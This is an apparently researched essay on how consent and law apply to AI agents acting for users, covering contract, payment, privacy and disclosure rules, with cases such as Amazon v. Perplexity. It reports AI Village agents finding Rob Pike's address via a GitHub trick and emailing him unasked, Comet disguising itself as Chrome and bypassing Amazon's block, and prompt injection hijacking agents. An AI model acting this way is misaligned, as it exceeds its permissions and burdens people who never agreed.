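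Current models have picked up much of this understanding, and an agent may interpret a vague instruction better than a new temp would. The duties are harder to replace, because an agent can't owe anyone loyalty as a secretary does or bear the consequences of a mistake. Those duties have to fall on its maker, but for now some makers tell users that the users are responsible. South adds that an agent working in a browser usually impersonates its user. When a secretary signs a letter "on behalf of" someone, the recipient can check anything surprising with that person, but a website that receives only the user's login has no sign that an agent is acting.

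The permission may also later cover features that didn't exist when the user granted it, as can happen with notification access. If people consent to a description, their consent ends when the description stops being accurate. But a maker can ask again, so the problem is with permissions that expand without notice, not with standing permissions in general.

A user who refuses may lose the whole service. This is the weakest objection for most consumers, who managed without background agents until recently and can decline one without hardship. It is stronger for employees whose employer has chosen the agent and set its policy, and where a company ties a permission to a service that doesn't need it. An agent can't manage a mailbox it can't read, so requiring mail access is fair. If the company also required access to every notification on the user's phone, the user's agreement would be much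 weaker evidence that they wanted to share their notifications.

Solove's main objection applies even to users who read everything. On Solove's account, privacy law relies on "self-management": it gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. But people decide about one permission at a time, while harm often comes from the combination. An agent connected to ten sources of personal data can combine them in 45 pairs, but users approve only the individual sources during setup. Access to a calendar or a shopping account seems harmless on its own, but together they may reveal when a home will be empty. Jenkins and colleagues make a similar point about a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries.

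Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, name three ways digital consent goes wrong. It can be unwitting, when people don't know what they have agreed to; coerced, when refusing would mean losing too much; or incapacitated, when the person, such as a child, isn't able to consent. They argue that consent works best when requests are infrequent, the possible harm is vivid, and people have reason to take the decision seriously. Connecting a bank account meets all three tests. A request to turn on notifications is infrequent, but the possible harm isn't vivid, because people don't picture their sister's messages when they read the word "notifications". Requests to approve each routine reply are too frequent, so the tests count against constant prompts as well as buried opt-ins.

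### Whether consent is worth repairing

Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, describes privacy scholars as abandoning notice and consent "in droves" because it does so little to protect privacy. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, find that US law has come to rely more heavily on consent even as doubts about its moral force have grown.

Solove's more recent proposal, *Murky Consent*, treats most privacy consent as a fiction somewhere between full consent and none. In a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024), Solove argues that such consent should give companies less power and come with duties. This approach suits background agents well. A company could treat a switch turned on during setup as consent to read notifications for the feature the user was setting up, but it would have a duty not to use them in ways that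 would surprise the user. That duty would give the user some of the protection that a secretary's loyalty gives an employer.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would instead strengthen consent by counting it only when it is real and requiring whoever designs the consent screen to produce reliable evidence that people understood it. Meta could do this cheaply by asking a sample of new users whether Muse can now read their Signal messages. If most said no, Meta would know that its switch was recording permission people didn't mean to give. The standard would add some friction, and Corren (2023) argues that regulators should count the burden of consent requests on individuals, much as they count the burden of regulation on firms. But the test would burden only the users sampled, and it may show that a simpler screen works better.

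The two proposals are compatible. A company could test its screens for the permissions that matter most, such as reading messages or spending money, and accept duties for the many small ones that few people will study closely.

### Four grants compared

The table applies the five conditions to a "skip all approvals" mode that a user deliberately turned on, notification access that a user turned on during setup, a feature that a company turned on and announced only in its release notes, and an instruction to book a flight to Denver on Friday for at most $350 in total.

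| | Skip all approvals | Notification access at setup | Feature in release notes | Booking with a price limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the permission concerns | Every kind of action the agent can take | Access | Whatever the feature does | One purchase, on partly stated terms |
| Act of agreement | Yes | Yes, if the user turned on the switch | No | Yes |
| Informed | About the general risk, though not its size | Often not about private messages | Only the few who read the notes | About route, day and price; perhaps not refund terms |
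| Specific | Broad, but clearly so | Names the source of the data, not its uses | The notes may be precise | Yes, apart from extras |
| Voluntary | Yes, if the other modes remain usable | Yes, if the agent works without it | Only if the user can refuse the feature and keep the rest | Yes |
| Revocable | For later actions | For later notifications; the maker may keep copies | If there is a switch and the user knows about it | Until the agent pays |
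| Verdict | Meaningful consent to not being asked | Meaningful only for uses the user expected | Not consent | Meaningful consent to a purchase that fits |

Choosing "skip all approvals" is more meaningful consent than the notification switch, even though it grants the broadest permission. Someone who picks it from a menu that also offers to ask each time has faced the exact choice at issue and decided against being asked. They can't later complain that the agent sent an email without asking, though they can still complain if the email was a bad one. The choice would not be meaningful consent if they had copied the setting from a tutorial without knowing what it did, or if an employer had required it. The consent also covers only what the agent could do when they chose the setting. If the maker later connects the agent to the user's bank, "all" will include actions the user never considered.

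The notification switch does not get meaningful consent because people underestimate what it covers. Adding one sentence could fix this, such as "This includes the text of private messages from apps you haven't connected." Some users would refuse after reading it, and those users have not meaningfully consented now. Until a company adds that sentence, it should use notifications only for the purpose it showed the user.

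The release note doesn't meet the first condition, however clearly it is written, because a user who reads it hasn't agreed to anything. A company can still introduce a feature in a release note if it gets users' agreement later, as OpenAI did with the sign-in form for its cloud browser.

The booking instruction comes closest to consent to a particular action, even though the user may never see the flight before the agent pays. The user chose the destination, the day and the maximum price, and let the agent pick any flight that fit. Seeing the exact fare first would add little for a traveller who only wants to get to Denver, but a lot for one who might have to cancel, since the instruction doesn't mention refunds. The instruction also doesn't authorise extras such as insurance, even if they fit under the limit.

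## What the law counts as agreement

Turning on a switch during setup can count as agreement in law even when it falls short of meaningful consent. Courts usually give more weight to what a person did, and what the other side could reasonably conclude from it, than to what the person had in mind. A bank deciding on a refund applies different rules from a data protection authority, so the same tap can be valid consent to a payment but not to reading someone's messages. The statutes and regulations below were in force in late 2026, except the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which was still a proposal.

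### Whether an agent's actions bind its user

Most American states had laws on agreements made through software before modern AI existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule. The uniform act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". This definition was written with ordering systems in mind, but it also fits a background agent.

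Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or checked the resulting terms. A program can also make a contract with a person. The same rule appears in current state codes, including the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* and the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*. A user therefore can't get out of a booking just by proving that they never saw it.

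Kadaboina reads section 14 as binding people to whatever their agents sign, including terms the agent never evaluated. That goes a little too far, because the section only removes the objection that no human reviewed the agreement. A seller must still show that the parties made a contract under the ordinary rules and that the order was the user's act. The second is usually easy to show, because section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters explain in their comments that this includes anything done by the person's electronic agent. They call the agent a tool, and a person who uses a tool generally answers for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

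If an agent answers a supplier's request to confirm 40 units with "Confirmed, thanks!", its user has probably bought them. The user let the agent answer mail, and the supplier had no reason to doubt the reply. The user would have a better defence if a prompt injection had caused the reply, because the order would arguably be the attacker's act. Under the comments, people can rebut attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery.

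Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes, but it rarely helps an agent's user. It covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. To undo the order, the shopper must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. If the user's own agent makes the mistake, the general law of mistake applies, according to the comments. Under that law, a party can usually cancel a contract over its own mistake only if the mistake was serious, the party hadn't taken on the risk, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be unconscionable.

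A hotel has some reason to suspect a mistake when one guest books the same nights twice, as reportedly happened when Muse was tested in Santa Monica, but an airline that sells a $28 insurance policy has no such reason. A court might also find that someone who gave an agent a vague task, after its maker had warned them that it makes mistakes, accepted the risk of mistakes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to treat cryptocurrency trades as void for mistake, even though programs had made them at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. Those programs followed fixed rules, so it is unclear how the case applies to agents whose makers can't predict their choices.

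### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency governs people (agents) who act for others (principals), such as an employee who orders stock for an employer. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants them to act. They have apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that they may act for the principal. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in this sense.

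Agency law is still a useful comparison. Suppose Matt Robb had lent his phone to a friend and said "answer the buyers". Whether the friend had actual authority to accept a low price would depend on what the friend could reasonably think Robb wanted. But the buyer could rely on messages from Robb's account, and wouldn't lose the sale because of a private instruction they never saw. Treating Muse as a tool leads to the same result more directly, because its messages then count as Robb's own.

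The comparison with a human agent fails when the user wants compensation. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the loss, but software can't, so the user has to seek compensation from the company that made it. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented both developers and users of an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

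In the EU, national law decides whether an agent's order binds its user. If the shop hasn't labelled its order button properly, the consumer isn't bound, and it shouldn't matter whether the consumer or the agent pressed it. If the label is correct, the user is probably bound even without having seen it. Under the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to enact, a seller can't rely on an automated action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This protection is narrow because few sellers would know what the user expected.

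### Terms that make the user responsible

Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, Paul reports, much as Google's and Anthropic's do for their browser agents. Such a term is an agreement between only the user and the maker, so it gives the maker a defence if the user sues over a bad hotel booking but doesn't give the hotel any rights. It also doesn't reduce a consumer's protection against unauthorised bank transfers, because federal law voids any agreement to waive that protection.

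European law limits these terms further. An EU consumer isn't bound by a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance against them. In the UK, a business that provides a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms. A term that made users pay for purchases they had authorised would probably be enforceable, but a term that made them pay for purchases that went through because the company's own approval check had failed would be much harder to defend.

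*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The business must also train the agent to obtain any consent that consumer law requires. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Most of the guidance concerns agents that deal with a company's customers, for example by handling refunds, but one example is a deal-comparison service whose agent works for the customer.

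The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) comes closer to products like Muse, describing a hypothetical agent that switches a person's energy supplier and cancels their subscriptions. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. These safeguards are illustrative and create no duties, but they are hard to reconcile with terms that put all the responsibility on the user.

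### Whether one approval covers later charges

The closest American precedents to "Allow Always" involve children's games. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Apple hadn't told parents that entering a password to approve one in-app purchase let their child keep buying for 15 minutes without further approval. Apple settled, agreeing to refund at least $32.5 million and to get express, informed consent before charging people for in-app purchases. It could still get consent to future charges, as long as people could withdraw it at any time.

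The FTC treated Apple's practice as unfair. Under the agency's governing statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. One commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented because most customers benefited from not having to enter a password repeatedly. The argument against asking an agent's user to approve every action is essentially the same.

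The case against Amazon went as far as a court ruling. Amazon at first let children buy items inside apps without a password. After it added passwords, entering one could allow more purchases for up to an hour. In 2016 a federal court in Seattle held that Amazon had unfairly charged people without their authorisation. The apps' pages mentioned in-app purchases, but the court didn't accept that this gave parents enough warning. Amazon later agreed to a refund programme covering more than $70 million in charges.

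Both cases count against a company that shows a user one purchase and records permission for many, but they don't rule out standing permission to spend. A button that read "Let this agent spend up to $50 a week without asking, until you turn this off" could meet the standard in Apple's settlement, because it states the limit and how to end the permission. The same permission labeled "Always allow" probably couldn't meet it unless the screen explained which charges were covered.

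Apple and Amazon also did the billing themselves, whereas many agents order from independent shops. A shop that receives a normal order has no reason to think anything is wrong, so the FTC would have to act against the agent's maker. In a similar case, *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for unfair practices because its software created cheques for users without checking that they had authority over the bank accounts. Meta and OpenAI reduce this risk by asking users to approve each purchase.

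### Subscriptions

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 applies to subscriptions in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, such as a free trial that turns into a paid plan. The seller must clearly disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

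The FTC used this law against Amazon over its Prime membership, alleging that the company had enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to leave. In September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. Amazon settled later that month for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime. The FTC's case depended on what the screen had led customers to think a button did, so the fact that they had pressed it was not enough to show consent.

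Test agents subscribed to an Austrian newspaper in order to enter a prize draw. The page may have stated the terms clearly, and the agents may have read all of them. In a similar case in the United States, the publisher would argue that it had disclosed its terms and received an order. The user would argue that they had never heard of the subscription, let alone given express informed consent to it. No court appears to have decided whether a user can give informed consent when only their agent has read the terms. If they can't, sellers may have to confirm subscriptions with the person who pays.

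### When a bank must refund the charge

Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, limits what a consumer loses to unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days generally loses at most $50. The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. But it excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission.

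The official commentary applies the exclusion even when the other person exceeds their instructions. If a man lends his sister his debit card to buy groceries and she buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund it. Suppose a user gives an agent a stored debit card and a limit of $350, and the agent spends $415. The user will probably have to pay the extra $65, whether the agent is a tool, in which case the user made the transfer, or is more like the sister, in which case the user gave it the card. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not end the user's liability, because the rule depends on whether the user has told the bank.

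The case is different when an attacker hijacks the agent, because the user never gave the attacker the card. US regulators already treat transfers as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks the consumer into revealing account details. A user whose agent followed a prompt injection would therefore have a reasonable argument for a refund, though banks may resist it. Credit cards come under a separate rule that also depends on authority, including apparent authority.

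EU law sets stricter requirements for the payment itself. Under Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive, banks must apply strong authentication to most online payments, typically a fingerprint or a code from a phone, and must link the authentication to a specific amount and payee. The payer must know both, and if either changes, the authentication code becomes invalid. The EU agreed on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, but the current rule still applies during the transition period.

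In a European version of the Denver booking, a user who approved €342 for the airline would have to authenticate again if the total rose to €415. An instruction to spend "up to €350 with any airline" doesn't fit this procedure. Exceptions include some payments under €30 and payments to payees on a trusted list. A customer can also authorise a company in advance to collect later payments, as with a subscription. If that authorisation gave no exact amount and the company takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for the money back.

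The European rule nearly requires per-action review, but only of the amount and the payee, so the payment is valid even if the screen never mentioned the insurance.

### Whether consent to data use is valid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most demanding definition of consent. Article 4(11) requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove consent, and its request must be plainly worded and separate from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Authorities judging whether consent was freely given must consider whether the company required people to consent to data processing that its service didn't need.

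In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company's online lottery, whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to track visitors with cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because nobody could tell whether a visitor had noticed it. In *Orange România* (2020), it considered contracts in which a phone company's staff had ticked a box saying that the customer agreed to let the company keep a copy of their identity card. The court held that the customers' signatures didn't prove they had consented.

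Notification access that is on by default would clearly fail this test. Turning on the switch during setup would be an affirmative act, but the company would still have to show that the request was specific and that the user knew what it covered. That would be hard if the screen showed only "notification access". A release note involves no affirmative act by the user.

However, a company doesn't always need consent. The GDPR also lets it use personal data when it needs to do so to perform a contract, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The contract ground can cover an agent that reads someone's mail because they asked it to answer that mail. In 2025 a German appeals court let Meta rely on legitimate interests to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which are far less private than a mailbox. An opt-out can therefore be lawful in Europe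 even though it isn't consent.

The exceptions to consent are narrower for data on a person's own device. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company reads information stored on a phone or computer, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A message summary the user asked for could qualify, but an unprompted reminder would be hard to justify. Using sensitive data, such as health information, generally requires explicit consent or another special legal ground.

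The UK has kept the same definition of consent. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined agents in a January 2026 report. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that companies may describe an agent's purposes very broadly to cover anything it might do. Companies shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The ICO expects explicit consent to be hard to obtain unless people have a real choice, for example because the agent also works without the sensitive data. It also warns that an agent may infer sensitive data even when its purpose doesn't involve any.

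The ICO adds that users shouldn't be solely responsible for governing an agent, since most people lack the knowledge to do so. The report gives the ICO's early views and expressly isn't formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. When the ICO announced the report in *AI'll get that* (2026), it promised to work with developers that year to clarify what the law requires of them.

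The same definition applies to the cookie banners that agents accept. If a user has told an agent to accept all cookies, the click arguably expresses the user's wishes. Without any instruction, the click is only a step the agent took to reach the page. The website's operator would struggle to prove consent from that click, but may not know that an agent made it and will probably track the user anyway.

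American law has no general requirement of this kind. The definition of consent in California's privacy statute comes closest, since it excludes acceptance of broad terms of use and agreement obtained through dark patterns. But the statute mostly lets companies use data until people object, so the definition matters only in the few situations where a company needs consent.

### Whether a company can change the terms by posting them

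Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone contract and posted new terms on its website, adding charges and requiring customers to settle disputes by arbitration. Douglas kept using the service for four years without knowing about the new terms. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states held that he wasn't bound by them, since customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the website. The user of a background agent is in much the same position, because the agent is supposed to work without being watched.

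The same court set out a test for online agreements in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022). A website can bind someone who hasn't read its terms only if it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the person did something that clearly showed agreement. The company had put its notice in tiny grey print next to a large green "continue" button. The court held that visitors who pressed the button hadn't agreed to arbitration.

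Later decisions depend heavily on what the screen shows. In *Oberstein v. Live Nation* (2023), the court enforced Ticketmaster's terms because a readable notice near the button explained what pressing it meant. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a divided court refused to enforce terms that customers supposedly accepted by "signing up", when the buttons they pressed said "Continue" and "Redeem now". None of these decisions required the company to prove that anyone had read the terms. The terms presented on an agent's setup screen can therefore bind nearly everyone who ignores them, provided the notice is clear enough.

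Emailing new terms to users is more likely to bind them than posting the terms, but the company must prove what it sent. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the court wouldn't apply new terms to a delivery driver because Amazon hadn't shown that its email gave adequate notice of them.

Agents that manage mail can leave users unaware of notices they have legally received. Under section 15 of the uniform act, an email counts as received once it reaches the right mailbox, even if nobody is aware of it. Suppose a bank emails its new terms and the customer's agent files the message under "updates". The bank can show receipt, and a court might decide that someone who delegates their inbox accepts this risk. The drafters, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, left the effect of such a message to other law, so the customer could still argue that the notice was inadequate. An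 agent that sorts mail should therefore always show its user changes to terms, including changes to the agent's own terms.

The FTC has also objected to companies using data they already hold in new ways without consent. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of renting out customers' details after promising not to, and then rewriting its privacy policy to allow it. The settlement barred the company from applying such a change to data it had already collected unless the customer expressly agreed. By that standard, if an agent's maker had promised to use notification data only to silence notifications during meetings, it would need users' express agreement to use the data it had already collected for anything else, even if it updated its privacy policy.

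EU law deals directly with changes to digital services, including many that people get in exchange for personal data. The provider needs a valid reason stated in the contract, must tell the consumer clearly, and can't charge extra for the change. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the consumer, the provider must give advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer then has at least 30 days to leave at no charge. A release note alone wouldn't meet the notice requirement. But a company could argue that a new ability makes the service better, even if some users don't want it.

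### Proposed rules for agents

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules on digital design. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents that act on people's behalf among the subjects the proposal addresses. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect people who use such agents.

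The proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on manipulative design could matter most. Article 10 would prohibit any business from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the current ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The new ban would cover an agent's setup screen. It might also cover a shop page that tricks an agent, although the shop could argue that it had deceived only software. The user would still have paid for something they didn't want, which might count as a distortion of their economic behaviour.

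The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches. Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law took effect. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

British regulators have also published a joint paper, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, but it doesn't set policy, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. US agencies seem to have said less about consumers' agents. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on voluntary standards for how agents identify themselves and prove their authority. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked who may request a consumer's bank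 data as their "representative", and whether that representative should owe the consumer a duty of loyalty. If the bureau decided that it should, a company whose agent collected bank data might owe the consumer the kind of duty that a secretary owes an employer.

### Where a buried opt-in would probably hold or fail

Courts are most likely to uphold a buried opt-in when a third party has relied on it in good faith, and least likely to when the company that designed the screen uses it to justify its own charges or use of data.

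| How the permission arose | Where it would probably hold | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow Always" on a request about one message | A buyer enforcing a deal that the agent accepted | The maker defending a false statement by its agent |
| "Allow Always" on a request about one purchase | A shop that received a normal order; often a US bank refusing a refund | A company billing for later purchases it hadn't explained |
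| Notification switch turned on at setup | Many uses of the data in the US, if the company's statements were accurate | Consent in the EU or UK to uses the screen didn't describe |
| Setting that is on by default | Data uses that need no consent | Any use that needs consent under the GDPR |
| Feature announced only in a release note | Minor changes that the original terms already allowed | New charges, new contract terms, or new uses of data collected under a promise |

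These outcomes are predictions, since most of the cases involve people who pressed the buttons themselves. If they are right, a user can lose a dispute with the hotel and still have a good claim against the agent's maker over the same booking. Few people would find that claim worth pursuing if the booking cost $200 and the maker's terms required individual arbitration.

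## People and companies who never agreed

If the Meta employee turned on notification access, she gave up some of her sister's privacy to Muse as well as her own, though she had the right to give up only her own. In Manson and O'Neill's account of consent, people waive claims that they hold against others, and nobody can waive someone else's claim. A user can accept the risk of a clumsy email or a wasted fare for themselves, but not for the people who write to them, the businesses that deal with the agent, or the websites where it signs in.

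This doesn't give all of those people a veto. Someone who sends a letter can't stop the recipient from showing it to a friend. Outsiders can reasonably demand different things depending on who they are. A sister, for example, has different claims from a hotel or Amazon.

### What agents keep about other people

Most of the words in an inbox come from people other than its owner. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory could take in its users' friends, relatives and contacts, who have no way to opt out. Suppose a person writes to n people, and each of them has a probability s of using an agent that reads messages. The chance that at least one agent reads that person's messages is

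**1 − (1 − s)^n**

For someone with 50 correspondents, the chance that at least one uses such an agent is 64% if 2% of people use one, and 92% if 5% do. Friends often start using the same products around the same time, so some circles are more exposed than this and others less.

An agent may also keep a message for longer than its author intended. Signal lets people send messages that disappear after a set time, but an agent that has copied the text from a notification could still have it. Better record-keeping could make this worse. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs needed to trace an agent's mistakes can become a form of surveillance, and a full log of a mail agent's work would contain other people's emails.

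The usual defence is that human assistants have always read their employers' mail. When people sued Google for scanning Gmail messages to choose adverts, it argued in 2013 that someone who writes to a colleague can't be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens the letter. A federal judge in California, Lucy Koh, let the case go ahead because Google hadn't shown that people without Gmail accounts agreed to the scanning just by writing to someone who had one. The case ended without a final ruling on the point.

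The comparison is fair for an agent that reads a message only to answer it, but weaker if the agent's maker also keeps the message or trains a model on it. A human assistant works for one employer and forgets most letters, while a company whose agent reads millions of mailboxes could hold messages that one person sent to dozens of its users.

American law gives correspondents little help. Federal wiretapping law generally accepts the consent of one party to a conversation. California law requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, but it mainly covers messages in transit, and an agent usually reads mail after it has arrived. The GDPR helps correspondents more. It exempts a person's purely private activities, but not a company that supplies the means for them. An agent's maker that decides for itself how to use a correspondent's data therefore needs its own legal ground, and the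 user's consent doesn't provide one. If the maker relies on legitimate interests, the correspondent has a right to object. Few people will use that right, because they would first have to find out that an agent had read their message.

### Whether recipients learn that a machine wrote to them

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told no later than the first interaction, and a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. This duty falls on the agent's maker, and someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

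The rule appears to cover an agent that bargains with a buyer by itself. It may not cover an email that the user read and approved, since the recipient is then arguably corresponding with the user. Article 50 also requires makers to mark generated text so that software can detect it, but an ordinary recipient won't see a hidden mark. The marking requirement starts later for systems already on the market.

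Several American states have narrower laws. The last column of the table considers a private person whose agent sells one second-hand item.

| Law | In force since | What it requires | Private seller's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Makers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI | Probably covered |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to drive a sale or sway a vote | Only if the seller meant to deceive; an account that a person mostly runs may not count as a bot |
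| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024 | A business must say that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks; some licensed professions must volunteer this | Probably not covered |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Anyone trading with consumers must disclose AI that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person | Doubtful for a one-off sale |

The state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses, so they are poorly suited to cases where the consumer uses the agent. They probably wouldn't help a hotel that gets an email from a guest's agent.

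Even a clear label may not say whether the sender read the message, which is what the recipient most needs to know. "Written with AI" could describe a letter that its sender corrected line by line or one that nobody read. A note such as "Sent by Matt's agent; Matt hasn't seen this message" would have given the Marketplace buyer a good reason to check before travelling.

### The thank-you emails of December 2025

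The group AI Digest runs AI Village, a public experiment in which leading AI models use real tools, including email. In December 2025, AI Digest told the models to do random acts of kindness. The agents decided to send appreciative emails to programmers and educators they had never contacted before, according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, which draws on a reconstruction by the developer Simon Willison. On Christmas Day they sent one to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, whose angry response spread widely on the social network Bluesky.

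Pike hadn't given the agents an email address. They found it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which displays the author's email address. They then checked Gmail's Sent folder to confirm the message had gone. The agents had a goal and a working email account, but nobody had told them to email anyone.

The operators later changed the agents' prompt to stop unsolicited email, and emailexpert confirmed the change by reviewing the agents' activity. This was a reasonable response, but instructions can fail, as Summer Yue's did. Software that blocked email to anyone not on a list of permitted recipients would be more reliable.

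Email specialists disagree about whether the messages were spam. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, while M3AAWG, an industry group, focuses on deceptive practices that make bulk mail look personal. emailexpert argues that the agents violated both standards, partly because checking the Sent folder simulated a human sender. The Sent folder argument is unconvincing because the recipient never saw the check. The messages were probably legal in the United States, whose main anti-spam law covers commercial email.

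A disclosure rule wouldn't have helped either, because the email to Pike identified Claude Opus 4.5 as its author. The better complaint is that no person had decided the message was worth Pike's time, since people value a thank-you note largely because somebody took the trouble to write it.

### Buyers, hotels and restaurants

Someone who deals with an agent can often hold the agent's user to what the agent agreed to, but that right has limited use. The Marketplace buyer may have had a contract for a keyboard, but few people would sue over one, and the contract wouldn't restore the buyer's lost evening.

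People and companies dealing with an agent also rely on statements that aren't promises, such as "Yep I'm here!" In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hotel that relied on a guest's agent could try an argument like the passenger's, but it might fail because the decision rested on the care that a business owes its customers.

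Other losses are too small for anyone to seek compensation. When Muse reportedly booked the same Santa Monica hotel stay twice, the staff had to sort it out. Suppose an agent asks 20 sellers for their best price on a sofa. If each seller spends three minutes replying, they spend an hour between them, and 19 of them get nothing for it. A person shopping by hand would probably have written to three or four. The user agreed to the agent's enquiries because they take the user almost no effort, so that agreement is a poor guide to whether the agent should send them. Capping the number of sellers the agent contacts would prevent most of this wasted time.

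### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites are better placed than a private seller to object, and Amazon has done so in court. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, dates the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

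In August 2025 Amazon noticed the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser operating in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user-agent string, and Amazon objected that Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent. Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

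Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and its Californian counterpart. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had described Amazon's earlier legal threat as bullying. In court, it mainly argued that its users, rather than Perplexity itself, were visiting Amazon.

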